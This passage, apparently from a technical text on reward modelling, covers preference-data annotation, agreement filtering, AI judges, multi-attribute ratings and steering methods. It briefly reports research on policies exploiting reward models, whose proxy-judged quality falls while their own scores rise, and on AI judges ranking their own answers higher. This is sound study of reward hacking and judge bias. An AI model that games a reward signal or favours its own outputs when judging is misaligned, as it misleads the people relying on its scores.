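The weighted version multiplies the loss for each pair by its grade, so a pair graded "much better" counts three times as much as one graded "slightly better". The differences are small, but they suggest that strength of preference is useful and that ratings and comparisons complement each other.

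Grades are comparable only if annotators use the scale the same way. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tests reward models against annotators who consistently overstate or understate their preferences. Annotators from different companies may also use the scale differently. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI, which supplied the annotators for the English parts of HelpSteer3-Preference, may have trained them, deliberately or not, to give firmer verdicts.

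### How HelpSteer2 collected and filtered its labels

The first HelpSteer had one annotator per response. Early trials convinced NVIDIA that agreement between annotators was crucial for training, so for HelpSteer2 it hired about 1,000 people through Scale AI, up from 200, and introduced a longer procedure:

1. At least three annotators rate both responses to a prompt, one after the other, for helpfulness and four other qualities. Seeing both responses helps them give consistent scores.
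2. If their helpfulness ratings differ by more than two points, two more annotators rate the response.
3. The team keeps the three ratings that are closest together.
4. Scale AI reviews every annotation at least twice, and removes the work of annotators whom it distrusts or who regularly disagree with others.
5. The team drops a prompt if the three remaining helpfulness ratings for either response still differ by more than two points.

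Each response had 3.41 annotators on average. If every response had either three or five, about one in five needed two extra annotators. The last step removed about 10% of the samples, and the whole procedure discarded about half of all annotations.

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

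κ = 1 − (average squared difference between two annotators' ratings of the same response) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

The chance figure is the average squared difference after pairing the annotators' ratings at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that annotators agree no better than chance. Suppose two annotators differ by one point on half of the responses and agree on the rest. Their average squared difference is 0.5. If random pairing gives 2.5, kappa is 1 − 0.5/2.5, or 0.8. Squaring makes a four-point disagreement count 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement.

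| Stage | Weighted kappa for helpfulness |
|---|---|
| First annotations | 0.465 |
| After clearer guidelines, selection of the closest three ratings and Scale AI's checks | 0.706 |
| After removal of prompts with ratings still more than two points apart | 0.791 |

Some of the first increase probably reflects better judging, because NVIDIA and Scale AI settled how to treat difficult cases, such as how to rate helpfulness when the prompt is unclear. But the 0.706 also reflects keeping only the three closest ratings, which raises kappa even if nobody judges any better.

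### How selection raises measured agreement

Suppose five annotators compare two responses on the scale from −3 to 3 and give these labels:

−3, −1, 1, 2, 2

The three closest labels are 1, 2 and 2. Their average is 1.67, which rounds to 2, so the dataset records that the second response is better. The average of all five labels is 0.2, which rounds to 0, or no preference. The average squared difference between pairs of annotators falls from 9.4 among all five to 0.67 among the three who remain. Dropping two labels makes agreement look much higher, but the two people who gave them preferred the first response, one of them strongly.

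When annotators choose between A and B, at least three of any five labels must match. If a developer keeps only the three closest labels for each comparison, those labels will agree perfectly and kappa will be 1, the highest possible value, even if all five annotators chose by tossing a coin.

HelpSteer2-Preference shows how much filtering can raise agreement without any relabelling. The raw labels had a kappa of 0.489. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar labels for each pair and removed the 10% of pairs whose labels still differed by more than two points, which raised kappa to 0.843. They then removed the 22% of remaining pairs whose average label rounded to zero, and kappa reached 0.878. HelpSteer3-Preference selects three labels in the same way, so its kappa of 0.890 also measures agreement only among the labels that were kept. The raw kappa is a better guide to how closely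 a new annotator would match the others.

Selecting for agreement can still improve a dataset, because an outlying label may come from someone who misread the prompt or wasn't paying attention. But it also removes labels from people who read carefully and had different preferences. HelpSteer2 acknowledges this and uses its two-point limit as a compromise between removing noise and keeping data.

### What disappears with the contested pairs

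*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines why annotators disagree. It uses the individual HelpSteer2 annotations, including those NVIDIA had filtered out, and MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. It counts a pair as contested if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs were contested.

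The researchers then sorted samples of contested pairs by cause. A pair can have more than one.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

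One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response had 356 words and the other had 53, and people differ on which length they prefer. Another user typed "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database system). One response described such a server and the other began to act as one, and both are reasonable readings of the request. The percentages are rough because they come from small samples and the researchers agreed only moderately on the causes of disagreement (their kappa was just under 0.6).

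If a developer removes these pairs, the reward model is never trained on cases where reasonable people differ. If the developer keeps them with a majority label, the model can score the two responses almost as far apart as it would if annotators had agreed. Zhang and colleagues found this when they trained an eight-billion-parameter reward model on HelpSteer2's combined ratings. The average gap between the two scores was 1.57 points where annotators agreed on the better response, and 1.34 where they had strong preferences in opposite directions. A policy trained with such scores would learn to consistently favor one kind of response on matters that divide its users. Training on every individual label did not solve the problem, but a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response was better at telling contested pairs from agreed ones.

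*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) instead keeps the vote count by giving each response a "soft" label, which is its share of the votes, with a tie counting as half a vote for each response. In the example with five annotators, three preferred the second response, so its soft label is 0.6. The Bradley-Terry loss is then lowest when the second response scores log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, higher than the first. With an ordinary label, training would keep widening the gap. However, soft labels need several judgements per pair, and the shares are imprecise with three to five votes.

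Some evidence also favors clear pairs. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) simulated preference data in which between 10% and 80% of the pairs were nearly even, with a 40% to 60% chance of either response winning. The resulting choices got worse as the share of nearly even pairs rose. Each of these pairs replaced a clearer one in the simulation, so the result does not show whether developers should discard contested pairs they already have.

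### One label for training, several for testing

Meta directly tested how much agreement training labels need. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Three annotators independently chose the more engaging response in each pair taken from user traffic. Meta then made three training sets from the same annotations: one with only the unanimous pairs, one with all three labels for every pair, and one with a single randomly chosen label per pair.

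Each set was used to train a pointwise reward model, which scores each response separately, and a pairwise one, which reads both responses and picks one. Each test pair had either one random label or a label that all three annotators agreed on.

| Training labels | Pointwise, single test labels | Pointwise, unanimous test labels | Pairwise, single test labels | Pairwise, unanimous test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
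| None (baseline) | 59.0% | 66.8% | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| All three labels | 58.9% | 70.6% | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% | 60.7% | 72.5% |

Accuracy on the unanimous test differed by at most 0.8 percentage points across the three training sets. The choice of test mattered much more. All three pointwise models gained about four points on the unanimous pairs, but two of them showed no improvement when tested on single labels. The pairwise models gained five points or more on the unanimous pairs but at most 2.4 on single labels.

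Random errors in training labels tend to cancel out over many pairs, because the reward model learns what the labels have in common. But errors in test labels directly limit the score a model can get. For example, if three annotators split two to one on each pair and the test uses one of their labels at random, a reward model that always picked the majority's choice would score about 67% on those pairs.

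For a developer with a fixed budget, this supports buying one label per pair for training and several for testing. *ResponseRank* (2025) does this with MultiPref, training on one of the four annotations and testing on the majority vote. But Nie and colleagues studied engagement, which is largely a matter of taste, and they caution that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement. NVIDIA's results do not settle whether they do. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 66.1% on RewardBench after training on the first HelpSteer and 88.8% after training on HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 had more annotators per response, but it also had stronger and more varied responses, so better labels may explain only part of the gain.

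### AI judges as labellers

An AI judge reads the prompt, the two responses and a set of instructions, then either chooses a response or scores each one. The instructions can be the same ones that human annotators receive. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives its AI judges almost the same guidelines as its human annotators, along with up to eight labelled pairs as examples.

The main attraction of using models as labelers is their lower cost. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, a study of hate speech on TikTok, 3,800 human labels cost $316 and the same number from GPT-5.2 cost $4.10. Strong models can cost much more. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports costs per text of about £0.41 for three crowdworkers, $0.36 for GPT-5.2 Pro and at most $0.0025 for a model on the researchers' own hardware. Both studies used short texts with simple labels. A person needs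 far more time to compare two long responses, so the saving on preference data may be larger.

How well AI labels match human ones depends on the task. A statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), concludes that AI labels can match human labels for training on summaries and dialogue. It adds that many developers still use some human labels as a reference for quality.

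Expert judgement is harder to reproduce. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared AI judges and reward models with scientists' ratings of AI-written hypotheses. Even the best reward model trained on the scientists' ratings agreed with them on only about 61% of pairs. AI judgements can also differ from readers' behaviour. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) compared the qualities that language models associate with popular answers against actual engagement on online platforms. The models' preferences were consistent with one another but did not always match what people engaged with, and the models may have given too much weight to explicit logical structure.

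The format of the question also matters. In the study of hypotheses, the AI judges did better when they compared two hypotheses directly than when they scored each one, because separate scores can tie. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) found the opposite for summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness, where separate scores agreed more closely with human labels. A developer therefore has to check the format against some human labels for each task.

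The order of the responses also affects the result. In HelpSteer2-Preference, people favoured the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, though this may be only because stronger models more often supplied the second response. Wang and colleagues cite position biases of 25% to 75% for early AI judges based on GPT-4 and Claude. A common remedy is to show the judge each pair in both orders.

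An AI judge's accuracy limits the quality of its labels. Wang and colleagues argue that UltraFeedback could be no better than its judge, GPT-4, which scored 86.0% on RewardBench, well below the best reward models trained on human labels. A reward model that learns from the judge's labels is less strictly limited. The HelpSteer2 paper lists one trained with GPT-4's labels that scored 90.8% on the same benchmark. Some of its advantage over GPT-4 may be artificial, because GPT-4 also determined some of the benchmark's correct answers. But a reward model can average out a judge's random mistakes, as Meta's models did with single human labels, though not a mistake the judge makes every time.

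A model's preference for its own style would be a mistake of this kind. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then rank all eight answers to each question with authorship hidden. For every answer, the researchers compared the rank from the model that wrote it with the average rank from the other seven. Both ranks are for the same answer, so a model doesn't appear biased just because it writes better answers. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by an average of 1.22 places. The difference ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

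Naming the writers reduced the bias slightly, and removing the scoring criteria left it almost unchanged. Ansari and colleagues think the models may respond to familiar style or kinds of evidence. The study shows that judges disagree in ways that favor themselves, but it doesn't show which judge is closest to expert opinion, because doctors had not finished ranking the answers.

Other studies found that judges favored their own model family much less. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared how often judges from each of three model families preferred that family's output with how often the other judges preferred it. The differences were +3.80% for Gemma, +2.63% for Llama and −2.78% for Qwen. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) used human scores to control for differences in quality and found no significant preference for a judge's own family.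 The studies used different tasks, models and measures, so a developer cannot assume that a particular judge is fair or biased.

The risk is greatest when the judge also wrote some of the responses, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback. Using a different model from the same family may not help. In the medical study, judges ranked their family's two answers an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, although this average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer. Ansari and colleagues recommend a panel of judges from several families.

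## Rating several attributes instead of one overall preference

A preference label records which response won but not why. If a long, correct response beats a short, wrong one, the label doesn't show whether it won for being correct or for being long. When longer responses win more often across a dataset, the reward model can learn to score responses by their length. In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) gave this as a reason to have annotators rate several qualities of each response separately.

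OpenAssistant's volunteers rated replies for quality, creativity and humour. Many of the replies were helpful, but some were inaccurate, incoherent, oversimplified or wordy, and the creativity and humour ratings did little to explain the difference. Quality had a correlation of only 0.34 with creativity and −0.10 with humour.

### What the annotators rate

HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 record five attributes for every response, each on a scale from 0 to 4.

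| Attribute | What it covers | A rating of 0 | A rating of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Overall usefulness to the person asking | Misses what the user wanted | Does just what the user wanted |
| Correctness | Accuracy and completeness | All wrong, or no attempt at the task | Accurate, with nothing necessary left out |
| Coherence | Clarity and consistency | Impossible to follow | Clear throughout, without contradictions |
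| Complexity | Level of language and expertise | A child could understand it | An expert could have written it |
| Verbosity | Length and detail for the question asked | As short as it can be | Long, wordy or full of extra detail |

The HelpSteer2 guidelines describe every rating between the lowest and highest. A response that mixes right and wrong information gets a 2 for correctness, while one that leaves out something small but isn't misleading gets a 3. Annotators also tick boxes for particular faults, such as repetition or a missing key fact, and state how confident they are about correctness.

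Higher ratings are better for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Ratings for complexity and verbosity describe the response, and neither a high nor a low rating is good or bad in itself. Verbosity depends on the prompt, so two responses of the same length can get different ratings. If the prompt is a yes-or-no question, a response that restates the question and explains the answer is verbose, while a bare "yes" is succinct.

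UltraFeedback splits quality up differently. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5 on four aspects:

- instruction-following
- truthfulness, which covers facts and self-contradiction
- honesty, meaning that the response admits uncertainty where it should
- helpfulness

The rating model scored all four responses to a prompt together and wrote a reason for each score. For instruction-following, a response that meets the user's goal but neglects the stated restrictions gets a 3, one with minor deviations gets a 4, and one that meets every requirement gets a 5.

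A score for following instructions can partly measure thoroughness. Cui and colleagues print a sample in which a user asks for the general consensus on the best time to take vitamin D. GPT-4 rated how well each reply followed the instructions, giving a 3 to a brief reply, a 4 to a fuller one it had written itself, and a 5 to each of two longer ones. Its reasons for both lower scores mention a lack of detail, although the user had not asked for detail.

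GPT-4 also gave each response an overall score from 1 to 10. A reward model trained on the average of the four aspect scores reached 65.2% accuracy on the WebGPT comparisons, while one trained on the overall scores reached 62.0%. On three other test sets, the difference was one percentage point or less. Cui and colleagues suggest that rating aspects separately gives a more precise assessment, but they also point out that GPT-4 scored the aspects for all four responses together and scored overall quality one response at a time. The whole gain may therefore come from scoring the responses side by side.

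### From five ratings to one reward

To learn from ratings, a reward model needs one output per attribute. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues took a language model and added a layer that turns its internal representation of the finished response into five numbers. Training then reduces the squared difference between these numbers and the annotators' ratings:

loss = average over the five attributes of (predicted rating − annotators' rating)²

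A reward model can be trained by regression to predict the rating for each attribute. The loss is the mean squared difference between the model's predictions and the annotators' ratings. If annotators rated a response 4, 4, 4, 0 and 0 on five attributes and the model predicts 3.5, 4, 4, 0.5 and 1, the squared differences are 0.25, 0, 0, 0.25 and 1, and the loss is 0.3. Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, which compares two responses, this loss needs only one response at a time.

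To rank responses or train a policy with PPO, the developer still needs a single number. The usual solution is a weighted sum:

reward = w₁ × helpfulness + w₂ × correctness + w₃ × coherence + w₄ × complexity + w₅ × verbosity

An example from the annotation guidelines shows how much the weights can matter. The prompt quotes a paragraph about a song by the band Rudimental and asks whether it contains any religious comments, "Yes or No". The table applies NVIDIA's weights for its 70-billion-parameter reward model to the guidelines' ratings of two responses.

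| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.65 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.4 | |
| "No" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 7.6 |
| "There are no religious comments in the paragraph." | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6.7 |

The one-word answer wins. With a verbosity weight of 0, it would still win, but only by 7.6 to 7.5. With a weight of 0.2, the full sentence would win by 7.9 to 7.6. The order changes at a weight of 0.05, even though the annotators' ratings stay the same.

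The verbosity weight matters less when the responses differ greatly in quality. In another example from the guidelines, a user asks how to prevent and treat eczema. One response is a very long list of mostly sound advice, and the other tells the user to seek spiritual guidance. The list scores 6.75 and the spiritual advice 2.7. The weight would have to fall below −1.75 for the shorter response to score higher.

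Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA chose weights for their five attributes by searching for the combination that best separated chosen from rejected responses on RewardBench. The benchmark's builders therefore influenced how much brevity counted in the reward model's scores. To train policies, the team kept the weights for helpfulness, correctness and coherence and dropped the other two, so the formula for ranking responses differed between the benchmark and training.

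### Whether the attributes measure different things

Five ratings are more useful than one only if they carry different information. The table gives each attribute's correlation with helpfulness in both datasets. The last column is the square of the HelpSteer2 correlation, the share of variation in helpfulness that a linear prediction from that attribute alone would explain.

| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 | Share of variation in HelpSteer2 |
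|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 | 89% |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 | 25% |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 | 3% |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 | 0.4% |

The attributes' shares of the variation in helpfulness overlap, so they cannot be added up. In the original HelpSteer, correctness alone accounted for 72.7% of the variation (the square of its unrounded correlation with helpfulness, 0.8525). Wang and colleagues found that all four attributes together accounted for 73.0%, which they took as a sign that the attributes give a comprehensive picture of what makes a response helpful. Coherence, complexity and verbosity together therefore added only about 0.3 percentage points. Coherence looks important by itself mainly because incoherent responses tend to be incorrect as well.

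In HelpSteer2, correctness ratings explain 89% of the variation in helpfulness ratings. Helpfulness is rated from 0 to 4, with a standard deviation of 1.27, so predicting it from correctness alone would give a typical error of about 0.42 points.

Some of that remainder is noise. Weighted kappa behaves much like a correlation between two annotators, and for helpfulness it was 0.791 after filtering. At that level of agreement, average helpfulness ratings from two separate panels of three annotators would correlate at about 0.92. Helpfulness and correctness correlate more strongly, at 0.943. This is possible because the same people gave both ratings, so an annotator who misread a response probably marked it down on both. By this measure, the correctness rating is hardly distinguishable from a second rating of helpfulness.

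The guidelines contribute to the overlap between correctness and helpfulness. They count completeness as part of correctness, so a response that does not carry out the task scores 0 for correctness, however accurate its statements are. Failing to carry out the task is also most of what people mean when they call a response unhelpful.

Part of the remainder reflects real differences between helpfulness and correctness. The two answers about religious comments are equally correct, but "No" is more helpful because the user asked for a yes or a no. Such differences matter most when both responses are right, which happens more often as models improve. The correlations also pool responses to all prompts. A difficult prompt lowers both ratings for every response to it, which raises the overall correlation. A reward model mostly has to compare responses to the same prompt, and the correlation within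 prompts could be lower.

Verbosity is clearly a separate measurement from helpfulness, but their correlation of 0.060 doesn't show that length is irrelevant to helpfulness. If users dislike both responses that are too short and those that are too long, the two effects can cancel out and leave a correlation near zero. Coherence ratings have become less useful because nearly all responses in HelpSteer2 are coherent.

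### Ratings against preferences

For years, researchers could not fairly compare ratings and preferences as training data, because each dataset contained only one kind. Developers often converted ratings into preferences by treating the higher-rated response as the winner. This discards the size of the difference, so a pair rated 1 and 5 counts the same as a pair rated 2 and 3. In early experiments at NVIDIA, the conversion also produced relatively poor Bradley-Terry models.

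HelpSteer2-Preference made a direct comparison possible, because it has both kinds of label for the same prompts and responses.

Graded preferences need a loss that uses the grade. Let m be 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", and let the gap be the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The two candidates were

margin loss = −log σ(gap − m)

scaled loss = −m × log σ(gap)

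If a pair is graded "much better" and its scores already differ by 3, the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is 0.05 and the scaled loss is 0.15, so the model has little left to learn from the pair under either loss. The margin loss is 0.69, the same as the ordinary loss for a pair with equal scores, so it keeps pushing the scores apart. The margin loss relies on the assumption that each step in the grade is worth one point of score, while the scaled loss relies only on the assumption that strongly preferred pairs should get more weight.

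With the scaled loss, a model trained on preferences scored 92.7% on RewardBench, almost as high as the 93.0% for one trained on helpfulness ratings. The margin loss was no better than the ordinary one. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels matters little as long as training uses all the information in them.

The rating data and the preference data were not perfectly matched. A model can still learn about ratings from a tied pair, but the preference models trained only on the 6,766 pairs left after the team removed those without a clear winner. Annotators also stated their preference just after rating five attributes, so it may have been more considered than a preference collected by itself. The two kinds of label were close, with a correlation of 0.90 between the graded preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings.

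Training on all five attributes gave 92.4%, slightly less than training on helpfulness alone. The five-attribute model did better in the category where the model must choose between a good response and a great one (85.5% against 84.2%) and worse in the other three. The original argument for HelpSteer was that a separate verbosity rating stops a reward model from confusing length with quality. That should make the model more accurate, but on this benchmark it did not. Wang and colleagues add that a single output is simpler, because there are no conflicting attributes to weigh.

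Other kinds of richer labels don't necessarily help either. The annotators also wrote explanations of their preferences. A model trained to write such an explanation before naming the better response scored 88.1%, while one trained only to name the better response scored 90.0%.

Training a model first on helpfulness ratings and then on preferences worked best, but only with the scaled loss. In the second stage, the ordinary loss lowered the model's accuracy slightly, the margin loss left it unchanged, and the scaled loss raised it to 93.7%. Moving the model's parameters about 50% further in the same direction as that scaled-loss training raised accuracy to 94.1%.

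Ratings still have the practical advantage of a fixed scale, so a developer can filter a collection by keeping every response with a predicted helpfulness above 3. The 94.1% model has no fixed scale, and its scores on RewardBench's responses ranged from −33.5 to 2.7.

### Training on ratings and preferences together

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained one reward model on both preference pairs and attribute ratings. The model has a shared body with one output that gives a preference score, learned from chosen and rejected responses, and others that predict attribute ratings. Training reduces the sum of the Bradley-Terry loss on the pairs and the squared error on the ratings, so both kinds of label affect the shared body. The pairs and the rated responses can come from different datasets.

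The table compares RewardBench accuracy after separate and joint training. The smaller setting used 40,000 preference pairs with HelpSteer2's ratings, and the larger one used 400,000 pairs with UltraFeedback's.

| Output and base model | Smaller, separate | Smaller, joint | Larger, separate | Larger, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference score, Gemma 2B | 64.2% | 71.0% | 68.2% | 72.8% |
| Attribute ratings, Gemma 2B | 55.8% | 65.4% | 50.6% | 63.6% |
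| Attribute ratings, Mistral 7B | 66.0% | 79.9% | 76.3% | 80.7% |

Both kinds of output improved everywhere with joint training, but the joint models also had more training data, since each separate model was trained on only one of the two datasets. The attribute results also depend on how the ratings are weighted. The joint model's attribute score was a plain average of its predicted ratings, which with HelpSteer2 gives verbosity the same positive weight as correctness.

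Four additional attributes did not help in NVIDIA's results, so the preference score may have improved because of HelpSteer2's careful annotation rather than the number of attributes. Joint training with only the helpfulness rating would test which explanation is right.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether joint training makes a reward model harder to exploit. They trained reward models on one collection of preference pairs, then used them on prompts from another collection to pick the best of up to 405 responses and to train a small policy with PPO. A larger reward model, standing in for human judgement, scored the results. Its scores rose steadily with the jointly trained model. With several alternatives, including a method that scores length and quality separately, the larger model's scores fell in at least one of the two tests, even though the alternatives' own scores kept rising.

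Their explanation is that a response has to do well on several attributes at once, which makes a single trick less profitable. They support it with a theorem, which holds once both sets of outputs have been trained as well as possible on the shared body:

average attribute rating ≥ c × preference score − ε

Here c and ε are constants, and c is not negative if high attribute ratings tend to go with preferred responses. A higher preference score therefore guarantees a higher minimum for the attribute average, but not a higher average, and if ε is large the minimum may be too low to matter. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem, although they were scored by another reward model rather than by people.

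### Who sets the weights

Every reward involves some weighting of attributes. An annotator who gives a single rating for helpfulness weighs the attributes mentally, and nobody records the weights. If a developer instead searches for weights on a benchmark, the benchmark's labels determine them. In both cases, one set of weights usually has to serve every prompt.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, argue that fixed weights are too rigid. Safety should count heavily when a request could easily lead to a harmful answer and very little when someone wants help with algebra. Their eight-billion-parameter reward model, ArmoRM, sets its weights separately for each prompt.

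ArmoRM predicts 19 ratings that come from eight datasets. They include HelpSteer's five attributes, UltraFeedback's four aspects and overall score, a safety label and five ratings of code. The team rescaled them all from 0 to 1. Since no response has all 19, training skips the missing ones. The team kept similar ratings apart, such as HelpSteer's correctness and UltraFeedback's truthfulness, because people rated correctness and GPT-4 rated truthfulness, under different instructions.

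A small additional network then reads the prompt and produces 19 nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The team trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss on about a million preference pairs from ten datasets and left the rest of the model unchanged. The judges of those pairs therefore set the weights indirectly. About a third of the pairs came from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 was the judge.

Verbosity needed separate treatment. Most of the 19 ratings rose with it, and weights that cannot be negative cannot cancel that out. The team therefore adjusted each rating before applying the weights:

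adjusted rating = rating − λ × verbosity rating

The developers chose λ for each rating so that the adjusted rating had no correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback. So even though the model learns its weights, they decided by hand how much verbosity should count on average. Length and score can still be correlated for particular kinds of prompts.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, including the benchmark's optional older test sets, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model the team built it on. A HelpSteer2 reward model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. The improvement over the Bradley-Terry model comes from the ratings, the additional preference pairs and the changing weights together, so it does not show how much the changing weights contributed. Zhang and colleagues later matched ArmoRM's accuracy with a jointly trained model of the same size, which also learned its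 weights from preference pairs. They used about 20,000 rated responses, while ArmoRM used 585,000.

Because ArmoRM's weights change with the prompt, a developer can see how much honesty counted in the score of one answer but cannot read off how much it counts in general. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for examining the inside of reward models, warns that no single direction in ArmoRM's internal representation corresponds to its reward. The library uses the average of the 19 attribute directions as an approximation.

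The right weights for each attribute may also change after training. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) simulates this with ArmoRM's ratings. It trains a small Llama model on one mixture of the ratings, then evaluates it on five individual ratings, three of which were not in the mixture.

### Steering by attribute

Instead of fixing the weights, a developer can train a model to produce whatever attributes someone requests. The method behind HelpSteer's name, SteerLM, does this in four steps:

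1. Train a model to predict attribute ratings from human annotations.
2. Use it to rate the responses in a larger collection of conversations.
3. Train a language model to write each response when given the prompt and that response's ratings.
4. Optionally, have the new model write more responses, rate those and train on them too.

After training, the developer puts the desired ratings in the model's input. For the first HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues skipped the fourth step, which had brought little improvement, and requested a rating of 4 on all five attributes. Their model based on Llama 2 70B scored 7.54 out of 10 on MT Bench, in which GPT-4 marks answers to 80 two-part questions. This was the highest score at the time for an open model trained without data from stronger proprietary models.

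Someone still has to decide which scores to request, and the decision does not carry over from one dataset to the next. With HelpSteer2, requesting a 2 for complexity and verbosity gave better responses than requesting a 4. The team attributes this to the new dataset's longer and more complex responses, from which the model learned what each score on the unchanged scale meant.

SteerLM also has no mechanism to ensure that a response really has the requested attributes. SteerLM 2.0, which the HelpSteer2 team introduced, addresses this with Bayes' rule. For a prompt x and requested attributes a, the ideal probability of writing response y is

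P(y | a, x) ∝ P(a | x, y) × P(y | x)

P(y | x) is how likely an ordinary model is to write the response, and P(a | x, y) is the chance, according to the reward model, that the response has the requested attributes. Suppose an ordinary model is twice as likely to write response A as response B, but A has only a 10% chance of having the requested attributes and B has a 60% chance. Multiplying the two probabilities for each response shows that the ideal model writes B three times as often as A. The team had the SteerLM model write ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts and trained it towards proportions calculated this way, then repeated the process.

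SteerLM 2.0 scored 8.28 on MT Bench with a stricter judge, compared with 8.17 for SteerLM, 8.13 for a model trained with PPO and 7.96 for one trained only by imitation. It did not beat the imitation model on the three other tests of quality. On AlpacaEval 2 it won 29.9% of comparisons, and the imitation model won 32.9%. The team also used MT Bench to choose which version of each model to keep, so the MT Bench scores are the most likely to be inflated.

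Later methods steer a model without retraining it. *ORBIT* (2026) changes a model's internal activity as it writes to make responses more helpful, coherent and concise. It finds these changes using pairs of contrasting prompts, so it does not need HelpSteer's ratings. It compares methods by their smallest improvement on any attribute, so a large gain in conciseness cannot offset a loss in helpfulness.

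*Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to choose between finished responses according to a user's profile, which is a list of desired attribute ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A language model rates each response on each attribute, using five similar rated examples as a guide, and a simple rule picks the response whose ratings are closest to the profile. Adams and colleagues turned HelpSteer2 into a test of how well a system matches responses to profiles, with 500 prompts and 3,125 possible profiles covering all five attributes.

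On this scale, the answer "No" from the earlier example is rated 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the full sentence is rated 0.75, 1, 1, 0.25 and 0.5. For a user who wants a helpful, correct and clear answer in the fewest and simplest words, "No" matches exactly and the sentence is 0.61 away. For a user who prefers an answer of average length in slightly less basic language, the sentence is 0.25 away and "No" is 0.56 away. A weighted sum cannot express a preference for average length, because its weight on verbosity can only favour longer responses or shorter ones.

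The distance rule treats all attributes as equally important, though Adams and colleagues note that a developer could replace it with one that weights them by user or context. The data also limits which profiles make sense. HelpSteer2 has many correct responses, both brief and long, so a user's choice of length has a real effect. But its helpfulness and correctness ratings nearly always rise and fall together, so a profile that combines a high rating for one with a low rating for the other matches almost no response in the dataset.

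## Checking trade-offs with safety and reliance on length or style

HelpSteer2's five attributes don't include safety, so a response that explains how to make a bomb could earn top ratings for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. A reward model can also score good responses highly for their length or formatting rather than their quality, because the responses people prefer tend to be longer and more neatly formatted than the ones they reject. Developers need to check for both problems before training a policy, since training can amplify a small bias in the scores well beyond what was in the data.

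### Why helpfulness and safety have separate labels

Anthropic split HH-RLHF into a helpful part and a harmless part because the two goals often conflict. A model that answered every question would also help people who mean harm, but refusing every question would make it useless. If annotators gave a single verdict covering both goals, each would have to decide how much risk a useful answer justifies.

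Meta also collected helpfulness and safety data separately for Llama 2. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, give the practical reason that each task can then have its own instructions. Meta told safety annotators, for example, to concentrate on adversarial prompts, which are meant to provoke a harmful response.

The safety annotators also recorded which responses were safe. Both responses were safe in 47% of the pairs, and both were unsafe in 35%. The remaining 18% contrast a safe response with an unsafe one, and in all of these the annotator preferred the safe one. Meta left out every pair in which the annotator had preferred the unsafe response, reasoning that people should prefer the safer one. The data therefore contains no case where someone preferred a risky answer to a safe refusal.

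### Llama 2's two reward models

Meta trained one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness. The table shows their pairwise accuracy on Meta's own test pairs, including those where annotators called one response "significantly better".

| Test pairs | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, all pairs | 64.5% | 62.8% |
| Safety, one response significantly better | 94.3% | 89.9% |
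| Helpfulness, all pairs | 56.2% | 63.2% |
| Helpfulness, one response significantly better | 64.6% | 80.7% |

The overall figures are low partly because many pairs were close. When annotators called the difference negligible or were unsure, both models scored between 52% and 56%.

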